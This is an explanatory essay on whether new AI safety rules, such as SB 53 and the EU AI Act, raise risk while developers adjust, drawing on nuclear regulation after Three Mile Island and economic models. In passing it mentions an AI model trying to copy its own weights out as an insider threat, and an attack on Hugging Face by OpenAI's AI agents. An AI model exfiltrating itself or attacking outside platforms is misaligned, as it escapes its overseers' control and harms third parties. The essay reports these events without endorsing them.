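# Can new AI safety rules raise risk while they are being introduced?

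## What the claim says and why the dates matter

Transitional risk is the extra risk that exists only because organisations are adjusting to a new safety rule, and it fades once compliance is routine. The idea can apply to any technology whose safety depends on specialist staff, including nuclear reactors, oil platforms, ships, hospitals and, more recently, the most capable AI models. Complying with a new rule means interpreting it, documenting what the organisation does, reporting to the regulator, undergoing audits and changing working practice. The people best placed to do this compliance work are often those already finding and fixing hazards. Diversion is the shift of their time, or of management's attention, from reducing hazards to compliance work. The former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and some in the industry have warned that AI rules could divert safety staff. Any such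 effect would appear during the transition period, which runs from a rule's adoption until the organisations under it comply routinely.

In its strong form, the claim is that a new rule raises total risk for a time. The weak form is that the rule takes time from safety work but does no measurable harm. Suppose a company has forty people testing its models for dangerous abilities, and six of them spend three months on a new rule's paperwork. The company has lost eighteen person-months of testing, which is enough to make the weak form true. The strong form requires three more things: the lost testing would have caught something, nobody made up the gap by hiring or by dropping less useful tasks, and the rule prevented less harm in the meantime than the diversion caused.

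R(t) is the risk at time t with the rule, and R₀(t) is the risk there would have been without it. In the strong form of the claim, R(t) is higher than R₀(t) during part of the transition period, and the excess later disappears. Most of the difficulty with evidence arises because nobody can observe R₀(t).

### Three complaints that sound similar

People object to safety rules on other grounds, and three of these objections are easy to confuse with transitional risk.

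The permanent paperwork burden is different from transitional risk. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on complexity in AI governance, describes documentation, audits and certifications multiplying as a regulatory regime matures, until compliance becomes a dominant activity in its own right. This burden grows as a rule ages, whereas transitional risk shrinks, so a longer phase-in would not reduce the paperwork.

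A badly designed rule can also raise risk for as long as it is in force. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard, a maker of a general-purpose AI system that chooses how safe and capable to make it, and specialist firms that then adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak standard that binds only the specialist firms can reduce safety, while suitable standards on both the maker and the specialists improve safety and performance compared with no regulation. The result is purely theoretical, but it illustrates a harm that comes from which firms the standard binds and so would not pass with time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which predates the current laws, also noted that poorly designed regulation can increase risks to the public.

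A separate concern is that safety rules may slow innovation, which would mean fewer or later products but not necessarily more accidents. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) observes that policy debate often assumes a trade-off between reducing risk and innovating. Under that assumption, the rule does reduce risk, and the dispute is over how much innovation to give up for it. Albergotti's (2025) column *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* is also about innovation, despite its title. It relies mainly on OpenAI's warning that California might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 environmental law that Albergotti blames for long legal battles over building. That may be a good reason to dislike a bill, but it has no bearing on whether models become more dangerous while companies learn to comply.

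### Frontier developers and their safety staff

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts only a handful of private companies and leaves out businesses that build products on somebody else's model. Lawmakers define frontier developers mainly by computing power. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with stricter duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

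Safety staff at these companies do several jobs. Some run evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others work on safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages, with vetted users first. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists these examples from the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code that providers of general-purpose models can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against outside thieves and insider threats, which under the Code include a model that tries to copy itself out. After release, staff monitor how customers use the model, and an incident team contains any problems and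 works out why they happened.

The rules repeatedly refer to two kinds of document, safety frameworks and safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It typically lists dangerous capabilities, describes how the company will test for them, and commits the company to extra protection if a model has them. Kodama and Chen explain that under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough in a given use. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer has to argue that the chance of its system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between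 the 1960s and 1980s made people doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

Some compliance work is also safety work, such as an evaluation that a company runs because the law requires it. Time counts as diverted only if it would otherwise have gone into reducing hazards and now does not.

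### The life of a rule

A safety rule rarely takes effect on a single day, and each date brings a different kind of work. The AI Act is a convenient example because its dates are far apart.

When a rule is adopted, its text is final but not yet binding. Lawyers and engineers decide which products it covers and compare its requirements with what their company already does. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) describes this stage for SB 53, when companies were asking how to disclose their safety policies without giving away trade secrets. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, expected compliance to be fairly easy because the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". If she is right, the transition for that law is short, but this is an informed opinion, and nobody had measured how many hours the work took.

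The application date is the day a duty becomes binding. For providers of general-purpose models in the EU, it was 2 August 2025. From then on, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they had to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Companies write their first compliance documents and set up new reporting channels around this date, so this is probably when technical staff spend the most time on compliance.

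A grace period follows if the regulator cannot yet punish anyone. For general-purpose models it lasted a year, until 2 August 2026, the enforcement date, when the regulator could start penalising breaches. Companies can use such a period to finish documents and correct mistakes in their first attempt, or they can put the work off, so that it piles up just before the enforcement date. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. After the enforcement date, the work shifts to answering questions and defending earlier decisions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The people who can answer such questions are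 presumably the ones who handled the incidents.

The last is the end of grandfathering, which lets products that exist before a date keep to the old rules. The AI Act grandfathers some systems temporarily and others with no fixed end date. Generative AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output in a machine-readable way. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes the end of that extension. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, in fields such as recruitment, credit and medical devices, the main duties apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, and a system already in use by then stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly. When a temporary exemption ends, engineers have to alter products that customers already use. An open-ended exemption spares them that work but gives the owner a reason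 to leave an old design unchanged.

A study of transitional risk can go wrong by picking the wrong one of these dates. If it took the EU's enforcement date as the start of the rule, a full year of documentation work would fall in the "before" period, and any rise in risk during that year would make the rule look better. Companies may also act before a rule is final. Cropper, Fraas and Morgenstern (*Science*, 2017) give the example of the Cluster Rule, a 1998 US regulation on pollution from pulp and paper mills. Emissions of dioxin and chloroform fell markedly before the government issued the final text. The "before" measurement therefore has to start ahead of adoption, sometimes well ahead.

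### What would count as evidence

To show a transitional rise, a researcher would need to measure harm, or a close precursor of it, in the same way before, during and after the transition period. The researcher would also need a comparison group of similar organisations that the rule does not cover, or covers only later, to stand in for R₀(t). If the strong form is true, the covered group should get worse relative to the comparison group and then recover. A survey of staff hours could support the weak form but not the strong one.

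Researchers have made this kind of comparison for the Cluster Rule, using pulp and paper mills that the rule didn't cover as the comparison group. Chloroform fell by nearly the 99% that the government had predicted, toxic air pollutants fell by only about half the predicted amount, and fine particles hardly fell at all. Cropper and colleagues suggest that governments could create comparison groups on purpose by phasing a rule in and choosing at random which firms go first. They also warn that if a costly rule pushes business from covered firms to uncovered ones, it changes the comparison group too. Studies like this usually look for a rule's lasting effect. Detecting a temporary rise in risk would require the same comparison at much shorter intervals, and even the basic version is uncommon. Greenstone (2009) complained that nobody ever assesses whether many regulations work, and that agencies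 evaluate many others only before they take effect, when least is known.

Safety rules are especially hard to evaluate, partly because they often follow disasters. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) caution in *Recalibrating risk* that this is not always so, citing the US Acid Rain Program of 1990, which no crisis preceded. When a rule does follow a disaster, the "before" period contains an unusually bad stretch, and the figures would probably improve afterwards even if nobody did anything, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. The Federal Highway Administration's summary of *The Application of an Improved Accident Analysis Method for Highway Safety Evaluations* (1994) estimates the size of this effect using 13 Minnesota junctions that had received new traffic signals and 79 similar junctions. A standard before-and-after comparison showed injury accidents falling by 38%.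 After correction for regression to the mean, the fall was 23%, with a 95% interval running from a 43% fall to a 5% rise. The standard method also used a comparison group, so a comparison group is not enough to remove the bias if the treated sites were chosen for their bad record. A real transitional rise in risk could therefore be hidden by the natural recovery from a bad year.

Serious accidents are also rare, so a real increase is hard to distinguish from chance. In an industry that averages two a year, a new rule might raise the true rate to three. But even if the rate stayed at two, chance alone would produce three or more accidents in about one year out of three. There would have to be six accidents in a year before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard.

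Changes in reporting bias the figures in the opposite direction, and can show a rise that never happened. Claims Journal (2016) reported that American employers notified 10,388 severe injuries in the first full year of a rule requiring them to report within 24 hours. There was no earlier count under the same rule to compare this with. In air traffic control, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the rate of recorded controller errors had nearly doubled in three years. GAO attributed some of the increase to new reporting policies, but could not rule out that errors had actually become more common. For the following year, AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* gives 4,394 recorded failures to keep aircraft properly apart, up from 1,895 the year before. The US aviation regulator attributed the increase to the change in reporting, and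 noted that high-risk incidents had fallen as a share of the total. But a large increase in minor reports can lower that share even if serious incidents are becoming more common.

As of early December 2026, no study appears to have measured harm or safety staff time at AI developers before, during and after a new rule, although a limited search could have missed one. The closest systematic work, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), traces how developers reworded the commitments in their safety frameworks from one version to the next, but it does not measure staff time or harm.

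A good study would be hard to do even now. Almost every frontier developer is under the same rules, so there is almost no comparison group. Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice, but it is still bound by the AI Act and must show compliance by other means. Both SB 53 and the Code require developers to report serious incidents within days, so the number of known incidents will probably rise whether or not models are causing more of them. EU enforcement also began within weeks of an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Any change in safety work in the autumn of 2026 could therefore be a response to the new powers, the attack, or both. Soon afterwards, on 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act takes effect, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident where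 SB 53 generally allows 15 days.

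## How a new rule could raise risk before it lowers it

Nobody has measured a temporary rise in risk at an AI developer, so the case that one could happen depends on mechanisms researchers have described in other settings. Some of these roughly five mechanisms fit the definition of transitional risk much better than others.

### Experts do the paperwork

The simplest way a new rule could raise risk is by diverting staff from safety work to compliance. Suppose a law requires a developer to describe how it tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons. Only the people who designed the tests know what they measure, what they miss and why the team chose a particular pass mark, so their manager asks them to write the description. The company can't quickly replace their hours because new specialists take months to find and longer to train, so some testing happens late or not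 at all. The effect should fade once each year's document is mostly an edit of the last one.

The damage depends heavily on what work the staff drop. A sensible manager cuts the least useful work first, such as repeating a test that every recent model has passed, and the company may then lose a tenth of its safety time with very little loss of safety. The damage is greater if the paperwork falls to a few people. If the six testers in the earlier example had included the only two who understood laboratory biology, biological testing might have stopped altogether. Hiring helps, but only after a delay, because the same experienced staff have to interview and train the recruits.

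### Overload

A team with too many demands on it can make dangerous mistakes as well as fall behind. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models mathematically how a run of small, familiar problems can make an organisation collapse. The paper starts from the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The crew of one plane had to cope with an unplanned diversion, a strict limit on its working hours, narrow runways, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. A trained crew could have handled any one of these problems, but together they took up so much of the crew's attention that the captain took off without clearance.

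In the model, interruptions pile up until somebody resolves them. Stress is the speed the team needs to clear the pile in time, divided by its normal speed. Up to a point, stress makes people faster. Beyond that point they make mistakes and lose track, so the pile grows, which adds stress and slows them further. The hump-shaped relationship between stress and speed is known as the Yerkes-Dodson law, a much-disputed result that began with experiments on mice.

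The curve produces a tipping point. When Rudolph and Repenning raised the rate of interruptions by 100% for one minute, the simulated team sped up, cleared the backlog and went back to normal. When they raised it by 120% for one minute, the team sped up at first, but by about minute seven it was resolving fewer interruptions than were arriving, and it never recovered. Doubling the variation in the rate while keeping the average the same also caused a team that had coped throughout an earlier simulation to collapse after about an hour. If anything like this applied to compliance work, several deadlines in one month would be more dangerous than the same work spread over a year. Extra people would increase the load a team could handle before collapsing, but there would still be a tipping point.

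The model also suggests that stopping to rethink procedures, which is normally good advice, can cause an overloaded team to fail, because nobody clears the backlog in the meantime. New safety rules often require such rethinking.

A compliance deadline is very different from a cockpit emergency, though. The model covers interruptions that threaten survival and need an answer within minutes or a few hours, and it explicitly excludes annoying e-mails. Rudolph and Repenning also acknowledge that the hump-shaped curve often doesn't appear in studies of stress lasting weeks or months, which is the pace of most compliance work. The closest match at an AI company is probably an incident team trying to contain a misbehaving AI model while facing a 72-hour reporting deadline.

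For slower work, ordinary queueing theory is a better guide, and it gives a milder result. In the simplest textbook queue, where tasks arrive at random and a team takes them one at a time, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion is s/(1 − ρ), where s is the average time a task takes to do and ρ is the share of the team's time already in use. If tasks take one day on average and the team is busy 80% of the time, it finishes a new hazard report an average of five days after the report arrives. If similar-sized compliance tasks add an eighth to the team's work, it is busy 90% of the time and the average doubles to ten days. Managers can avoid most of this by handling serious hazards first, so the longer delay would fall mainly on problems that nobody yet recognises as serious.

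### Effort moves to what the regulator checks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. In the main version of their model, how tiring the work is depends only on total effort, so an hour on an unmeasured task is as tiring as an hour on a measured one but earns nothing. The stronger the reward for measured work, the more effort the worker moves to it. Their leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

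"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" concludes that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on every other task that competes with it for the worker's time. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for performance, even if some tasks can be measured well.

A regulator and an AI developer are in a similar position, with fines in place of pay. The regulator can easily check that a report arrived on time and covers every required heading, but it has much more trouble checking how hard the testers looked for dangers nobody had thought of. If the company can be fined a million dollars for a missing heading and nothing for a lazy search, it will probably move some effort from the search to the report. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because companies have their own reasons to look for dangers, including their reputation and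 the beliefs of their staff.

Unlike ordinary diversion, this shift has no inherent reason to fade, because a low-effort search is as hard to detect in a rule's fifth year as in its first. It is transitional only if regulators learn to check more of what matters, or if the measured work is heaviest at the start.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs, so that they don't compete for one person's attention. A developer could set up a compliance office to spare the testers the paperwork, but the office would have to consult them to describe the tests properly, so the separation would only be partial. A grace period would reduce the pressure to favour measured work while companies produce their first documents, but it would also weaken their reason to produce them at all.

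### Old routines go before new ones settle

Much of an organisation's safety depends on habits, such as knowing whom to call, which alarms matter and who checks what. If a new rule leads a developer to create a committee that must approve each model release, the engineers may assume for the first few months that the committee has examined the safeguards, while the committee assumes that the engineers already have. The safeguards would then get less scrutiny than before, even if the change took up no staff time.

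Sociologists have studied a broader version of this problem under the name structural inertia. In this theory, organisations survive by being reliable, and deep changes disrupt that reliability while people learn new routines and form new working relationships. The process of changing is therefore likely to be harmful, whether the final arrangement is good or bad. A safety rule could likewise raise risk while it is being introduced and lower it afterwards.

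The history of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years looks similar to the transitional pattern. A change at a newspaper immediately raised its risk of failing, but the added risk declined with time. A change also made another of the same type more likely for a while. Evidence from other kinds of organisation is mixed. Several studies found no increase in failures after a change, and one proposed explanation is that only changes to an organisation's core are dangerous.

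Even the positive results are weak evidence about safety. This research measures whether organisations close, which can happen without anyone being injured, as when a newspaper shuts down. Organisations also choose many of their changes, sometimes because they are already in trouble, which can make change look more dangerous than it is. A rule that forces every company to change at once would at least avoid this second problem.

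The theory complicates one popular remedy, which is to give companies more time. Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, derive a theorem that an organisation's chance of failing keeps rising the longer its reorganisation lasts. The result depends on the theorem's assumptions. But if something similar holds for accidents, a two-year phase-in could be worse than a six-month one for a company that spends the two years half reorganised. The longer phase-in would still help a company that uses the extra time to prepare and then switches over quickly.

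### A rush to act before the date

Grandfathering gives people a reason to buy or sell just before a rule takes effect. US standards cut the soot permitted from heavy diesel engines by 90%, starting with the 2007 model year. Truck operators expected the new engines to cost more and feared they would be less reliable, so many bought trucks with the old type of engine in 2006. Sales fell sharply in 2007. Demand for freight also weakened around that time, so the rule doesn't explain the whole drop.

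It's less clear that this made the air dirtier. A truck bought early lacks the cleaner engine its owner would have got by waiting a year, and may stay on the road for a decade or more. But it may also replace a much older truck a year sooner than planned. The rush certainly delayed some of the rule's benefit. Whether it raised pollution above what it would have been without the rule depends on what happened to the trucks the new ones replaced.

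The equivalent for AI would be a company releasing a model earlier than planned to escape a new duty. The danger would come from any testing it skipped to meet the deadline. The incentive is strong only if models released before the rule takes effect get lasting favourable treatment.

### What lowers risk straight away

Rules can also reduce risk from the first day, or earlier if companies act ahead of them, as the pulp and paper mills did before the Cluster Rule. Senior managers who have to sign a safety document may read it, ask questions and approve funding the safety team has wanted for years. Just writing down a procedure can expose a hazard. For example, a team that has to record who can shut down a model overnight may discover that nobody can. It can fix that in an afternoon, long before the regulator reads the document.

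In Rudolph and Repenning's model, a little extra pressure makes a team below the peak of the curve work faster. A safety team with some slack might therefore absorb a new rule without doing less testing.

Whether risk rises depends on how large the rule's effects are and when they occur. Managers' attention may fade within months, while a repaired shutdown procedure lasts. Paperwork is heaviest early, but many of the rule's main benefits, such as better safeguards, take time to build.

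### An illustrative model

A simple formula illustrates how these forces could combine, using invented numbers rather than estimates for any real rule.

Risk relative to before = 1 + a·c·e^(−t/τ) − b·(1 − e^(−t/θ))

Time t is measured in months from the day compliance work begins in earnest, and a value of 1 means the old level of risk. The second term is the harm from diversion, where c is the share of safety time that goes to compliance work at the start and a is how sensitive risk is to that loss. If a = 1, losing 30% of safety time raises risk by 30%. If the team drops only its least useful work, a is much smaller. The constant τ sets how fast diversion fades, with about 37% of it remaining after τ months. The last term is the rule's benefit, which grows towards a final risk reduction of b at a pace set by θ. After θ months, about 63% of the benefit has arrived.

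If a = 1, c = 0.3, τ = 6 months, b = 0.2 and θ = 12 months, twelve of the forty testers in the earlier example are working on compliance at the start. Risk jumps by 30% on the first day, then falls because the diversion fades while the benefit grows. It returns to its original level after about 7.2 months and eventually settles 20% below it.

By the time risk falls back to its old level, the company has been through seven months of extra risk. The accumulated excess, which is the area between the risk curve and the old level, peaks at about 0.9 months of risk at the old level. Lower risk afterwards gradually offsets this excess, which reaches zero at about 17.8 months. Someone who judged the rule after one year would find that current risk was already lower, but total harm so far would probably be higher than without the rule.

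The table below shows what happens if some of the numbers change. The last column gives the largest accumulated excess, in months of risk at the old level.

| Case | Rise at the start | Back to old level | Excess repaid | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 30% | 7.2 months | 17.8 months | 0.90 |
| Extra staff halve the diversion (c = 0.15) | 15% | 4.9 months | 11.0 months | 0.33 |
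| Same compliance work, spread out (c = 0.15, τ = 12) | 15% | 6.7 months | 15.0 months | 0.46 |
| Work spread out and benefits slower too (c = 0.15, τ = 12, θ = 24) | 15% | 9.7 months | 21.9 months | 0.65 |
| Rule half as useful (b = 0.1) | 30% | 10.0 months | 28.8 months | 1.14 |

Hiring enough staff to halve the diversion halves the initial jump in risk, but it cuts the largest accumulated excess by almost two-thirds, because the benefit overtakes the smaller harm sooner. This assumes that the extra staff are useful from the first day. If the company hires only after the rule takes effect, c still starts high, and training the new staff may push it higher.

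Spreading the same compliance work over a longer period also helps if the benefits still arrive on time, but a slower phase-in will often delay them too. In that case, risk still rises less at first than with the starting values, but offsetting the extra risk takes about four months longer.

In the earlier example of an industry with two accidents a year, the accumulated excess under the starting values peaks at 0.15 expected accidents, far too few to show in the records.

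The formula can't be evidence that risk will rise, because it always produces a rise at the start by assuming the full diversion and none of the benefit on the first day. If managers' attention and early discoveries lower risk on the first day and fade as fast as the diversion does, their effect can be subtracted from a·c, and the rise disappears if that effect is at least as large as a·c. The formula also leaves out tipping points, permanent paperwork and the rush before a deadline. And it assumes that risk would have stayed constant without the rule, which is doubtful for a technology whose abilities are growing.

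Nobody appears to have measured any of the five parameters at an AI developer. A company could measure c and τ most easily, by asking its safety staff to record their hours for a few months before the rule and a year or two after. Measuring the benefit parameters, b and θ, requires a comparison group, which is hard to find for frontier developers. The parameter a is the hardest to measure because it requires knowing how much harm an hour of safety work prevents. It matters as much as c, since only their product appears in the formula. A company that found 30% of its safety hours had gone to compliance still would not know whether risk had risen by 30% or by 1%.

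### A backfire that does not fade

The simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model shows why the harm from a weak standard can last. In it, the maker of a general-purpose AI model adds some safety first, and a single specialist firm can then add more. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, and both share revenue that rises with the final level of safety.

In one example, the cost and revenue constants are one, and the model's maker and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product ends up at 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the maker, to ensure the product reaches 0.49, the maker can add nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to do all the work to stay in business. The specialist complies because it still roughly breaks even. The product ends up at 0.49, and the maker's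 profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245.

The loss in that example is tiny, but it can be larger. With an equal split, the formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than having no rule. At 0.375, safety is a quarter lower. If the minimum is below 0.375, the maker would rather behave as though there were no rule. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't make the product less safe than having no rule, because the specialist must then reach at least the level the two companies would have reached on their own.

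This outcome is an equilibrium, so neither company can do better by changing its behaviour on its own. Experience with the rule and more compliance staff don't help. Safety stays low until the regulator changes the rule, for instance by raising the minimum or setting one for the maker too. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, the maker must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1. Safety is then double what it is without regulation, and both companies earn more. Even without regulation, each company wanted the other to invest more, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so.

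A gradual phase-in, however, could make this lasting problem temporary. If a regulator set a low minimum for specialists alone and raised it every year, the minimum would pass through the range where it does harm. Safety would fall while the minimum was in that range and recover once the minimum rose past 0.5. The phase-in would cause this temporary dip, and the regulator could avoid it by starting with the higher minimum.

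## US nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1981 the American nuclear regulator asked the companies it supervised whether its new requirements were harming safety, and concluded that they might be. The survey is probably the most direct evidence of transitional risk from any industry. The requirements followed the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor's core melted. Investigators found that the plant's staff had too little training and preparation to respond to an accident, according to GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985).

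The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, responded to the accident by requiring many changes at once. Thomas Murley, the official in charge of reactor regulation, described this period in NRC's *Briefing on Regulatory Impact Survey Regulations* (1990), the transcript of a public meeting. Utilities had to improve equipment and instruments, train operators to a higher standard, rewrite their emergency procedures and prepare for emergencies that extended outside the plant site. They also had to build emergency operations facilities, where staff and public officials could follow an accident and coordinate the response. In 1980 and 1981, NRC headquarters issued so many generic requirements, which apply to several or all plants, that some people began to worry about overloading the industry.

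The NRC was overloaded too. It stopped licensing new plants while it re-examined its safety programme, and issued no new operating licences for about 18 months after the accident. Environmental Law Reporter's *Regulatory Reform Arrives at the NRC* (1981) reports that the agency kept much of its staff on safety reviews even after the moratorium ended in late summer 1980. About 11 plants were nearly complete but had no licence.

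In this case, staff moved towards safety work, whereas critics of new rules usually fear that staff will be drawn away from it. The resulting delays cost as much as half a million dollars a day for a plant, but a reactor that hadn't started up couldn't melt down. However, the backlog created pressure to shorten the licensing process. In May 1981 the NRC removed a stage of internal appeal before a licence took effect, and Congress was considering bills to let plants start up before public hearings had finished. Environmental Law Reporter doubted that such hearings would mean much, because it would be very hard to argue for an expensive change to a plant already producing power. If these shortcuts let a design fault through, any resulting harm would be a delayed side effect of the safety drive.

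### What the 1981 survey found

Jim O'Reilly, head of an NRC regional office, led the task force that carried out the survey between April and July 1981. The NRC (1981) published the results in August as a 48-page report, usually called NUREG-0839. Senior NRC managers approached utilities they considered representative, including some still building plants, and sought the views of staff in different parts of each company, at head office and on site. The Christian Science Monitor's *A flurry of rules seen harming A-plant's control* (1981) put the number of utilities at 12 and reported that reactor operators took part as well as managers. The survey was done quickly, and Stello was already sending the finished report to other NRC directors at the start of July (*Survey by Senior NRC Management to Obtain Viewpoints on the Safety Impact*, 1981).

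Respondents complained that the NRC's actions were hurting their resources, staff performance, planning, schedules and the way their organisations worked. Lee (1991), a letter from the head of the industry body NUMARC, quotes parts of the report. The companies' basic concern was the number and scope of the requirements, which came from several parts of the NRC and were "poorly integrated as to their overall effect on plant operation and utility resources". Requirements also kept changing, which made them "a moving target which is wasteful of finite capital and manpower resources". In their strongest comments, respondents said the NRC gave the impression of "an uncontrolled organization".

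The NRC concluded from this that "the pace and nature of regulatory actions have created a potential safety problem" that the agency should evaluate further.

The finding is somewhat credible because it came from NRC managers, who had no obvious reason to invent a problem that was their own agency's fault. But the only evidence was complaints from utilities, which had plenty of reasons to object to rules that cost them money. A report that the NRC had done too much was also likely to be welcomed, because by the summer of 1981, as Environmental Law Reporter noted, regulatory reform had become a dominant influence on federal policy.

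The word "potential" also matters, because the survey supports only the weak form of the claim, that new rules took people and attention away from other work. It gives reason to suspect the strong form, but no count of accidents, near-accidents or lost hours that could confirm it. The NRC still lacked such figures a year later. In October 1982, one of its commissioners asked about the extent and cost of the changes it had ordered. William Dircks, who ran the NRC's day-to-day operations, could offer only NUREG-0839 for the complaints and a report for the Department of Energy for the costs (*Information on Extent and Cost of Backfitting*, 1982). That report based its estimate on conversations with some plant managers and others in the industry. Dircks knew of no cost survey by the NRC itself.

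According to The Christian Science Monitor, the people surveyed objected to the requirements as a whole and did not regard any single one as unsafe or unreasonable. This fits the overload mechanism described earlier. It also makes the complaint hard to check, because nobody could point to a particular rule as the cause.

Some of the problem predated the accident. Lee recalls that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had criticised a "preoccupation with regulations" in the nuclear safety programme and concluded that rules as voluminous and complex as those already in place could work against safety. If so, part of the burden on utilities in 1981 was permanent, and the post-accident rules had added to it.

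The NRC heard from another 60 utility employees at three workshops between December 1981 and May 1982. They reported high turnover in reactor crews. The burst of new training and paperwork may have driven out experienced operators, but operators may also have left for other reasons, such as better pay at the plants then nearing completion.

### Screening new requirements

The dispute centred on backfitting, which means requiring changes to a plant after the NRC has approved its construction or operation. A 1970 regulation allowed the NRC to order a backfit if it would provide "substantial additional protection", but did not explain how to decide whether it would. GAO found that NRC staff did not analyse whether backfits met this standard. While reviewing a licence application, they asked whether the plant needed some extra safety measure, and the utility usually installed it because waiting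 for a formal answer would have cost more.

Two utilities, for example, installed instruments to measure a chemical that helps control the nuclear reaction. The instruments cost about $100,000 per plant and made the plants more complicated to run because staff had to maintain and monitor them. The NRC later decided that the accidents they were meant to prevent did not pose a significant risk to the public. The industry estimated the total cost of backfits it considered of doubtful value at up to $90 million for each of the 35 oldest plants.

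The NRC found that another backfit, a revised requirement for testing emergency diesel generators, had made the generators less reliable. These generators supply electricity when a plant loses its normal power. This is stronger evidence that a safety rule can raise risk than anything in the 1981 survey, because it concerns the condition of equipment rather than people's opinions. But it isn't transitional risk, because if the test wears out an engine, the damage continues for as long as the rule requires the test, even after staff get used to it.

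In late 1981 the NRC created the Committee to Review Generic Requirements, a group of senior managers who examined any proposed backfit that would apply to several or all plants. A separate system dealt with changes at a single plant. Both required staff to document the expected safety benefits and costs. Staff did this for some new requirements but bypassed the process for others, partly because managers and engineers disagreed about what counted as a backfit.

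The NRC tried to settle that argument with a new backfit rule, which took effect in October 1985. The rule defined a backfit as any new or amended regulation, or new staff interpretation of one, that the NRC imposed after approving a plant's construction. A designated official had to approve each backfit based on an analysis showing that it would substantially increase protection. GAO thought that the main parts of a good system were now in place, but that it was too early to say whether the system worked.

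These reforms addressed the complaint about pointless requirements better than the complaint about overload. A committee that examines one proposal at a time can stop a useless one, such as the chemical monitor, but it may still approve ten useful ones that all need the same engineers at the same time. If respondents in 1981 were right that no individual requirement was unreasonable, a committee could have approved them all without reducing the total workload.

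### The complaint returns

If the problem was transitional, it should have faded as companies got used to the requirements. The NRC's second survey, eight years later, gives some idea of whether it did. According to Taylor (1989), *NRC Senior Management Survey of the Impact of NRC Activities*, the NRC conducted it because the industry was again saying that the agency's activities might not be having the intended safety effects, especially now that other bodies, such as insurers, states and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), were inspecting plants too.

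The NRC planned to visit 15 utilities and visited 13, in all five of its regions. A team of five or six senior managers spent a day at each. At most of them, the team met separately with five groups for about an hour and a half each, starting with reactor operators and ending with top executives. It promised confidentiality as far as possible and let people talk about whatever they wanted. Bert Davis, who led the survey, told the commissioners that people had seemed candid, but that it was "pretty hard to get examples" of the points they were making. He also warned that his counts of how many companies had raised each point were not statistically defensible. At one utility, an operations manager dominated the operators' session and had clearly planned what to say.

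Davis and Pederson (1990), in *Industry perceptions of the impact of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, drew two main themes from the interviews. The first was that companies gave in to NRC requests they thought had marginal safety value, because refusing might bring a poor rating in the agency's regular performance assessments, with financial and public consequences. The second was that the NRC took up so much of the companies' resources that "not unsafe" plants might have been safer still if the companies had been freer to manage themselves. The report neither endorsed nor rejected these views, but the NRC itself had concluded in 1981 that there was a potential safety problem.

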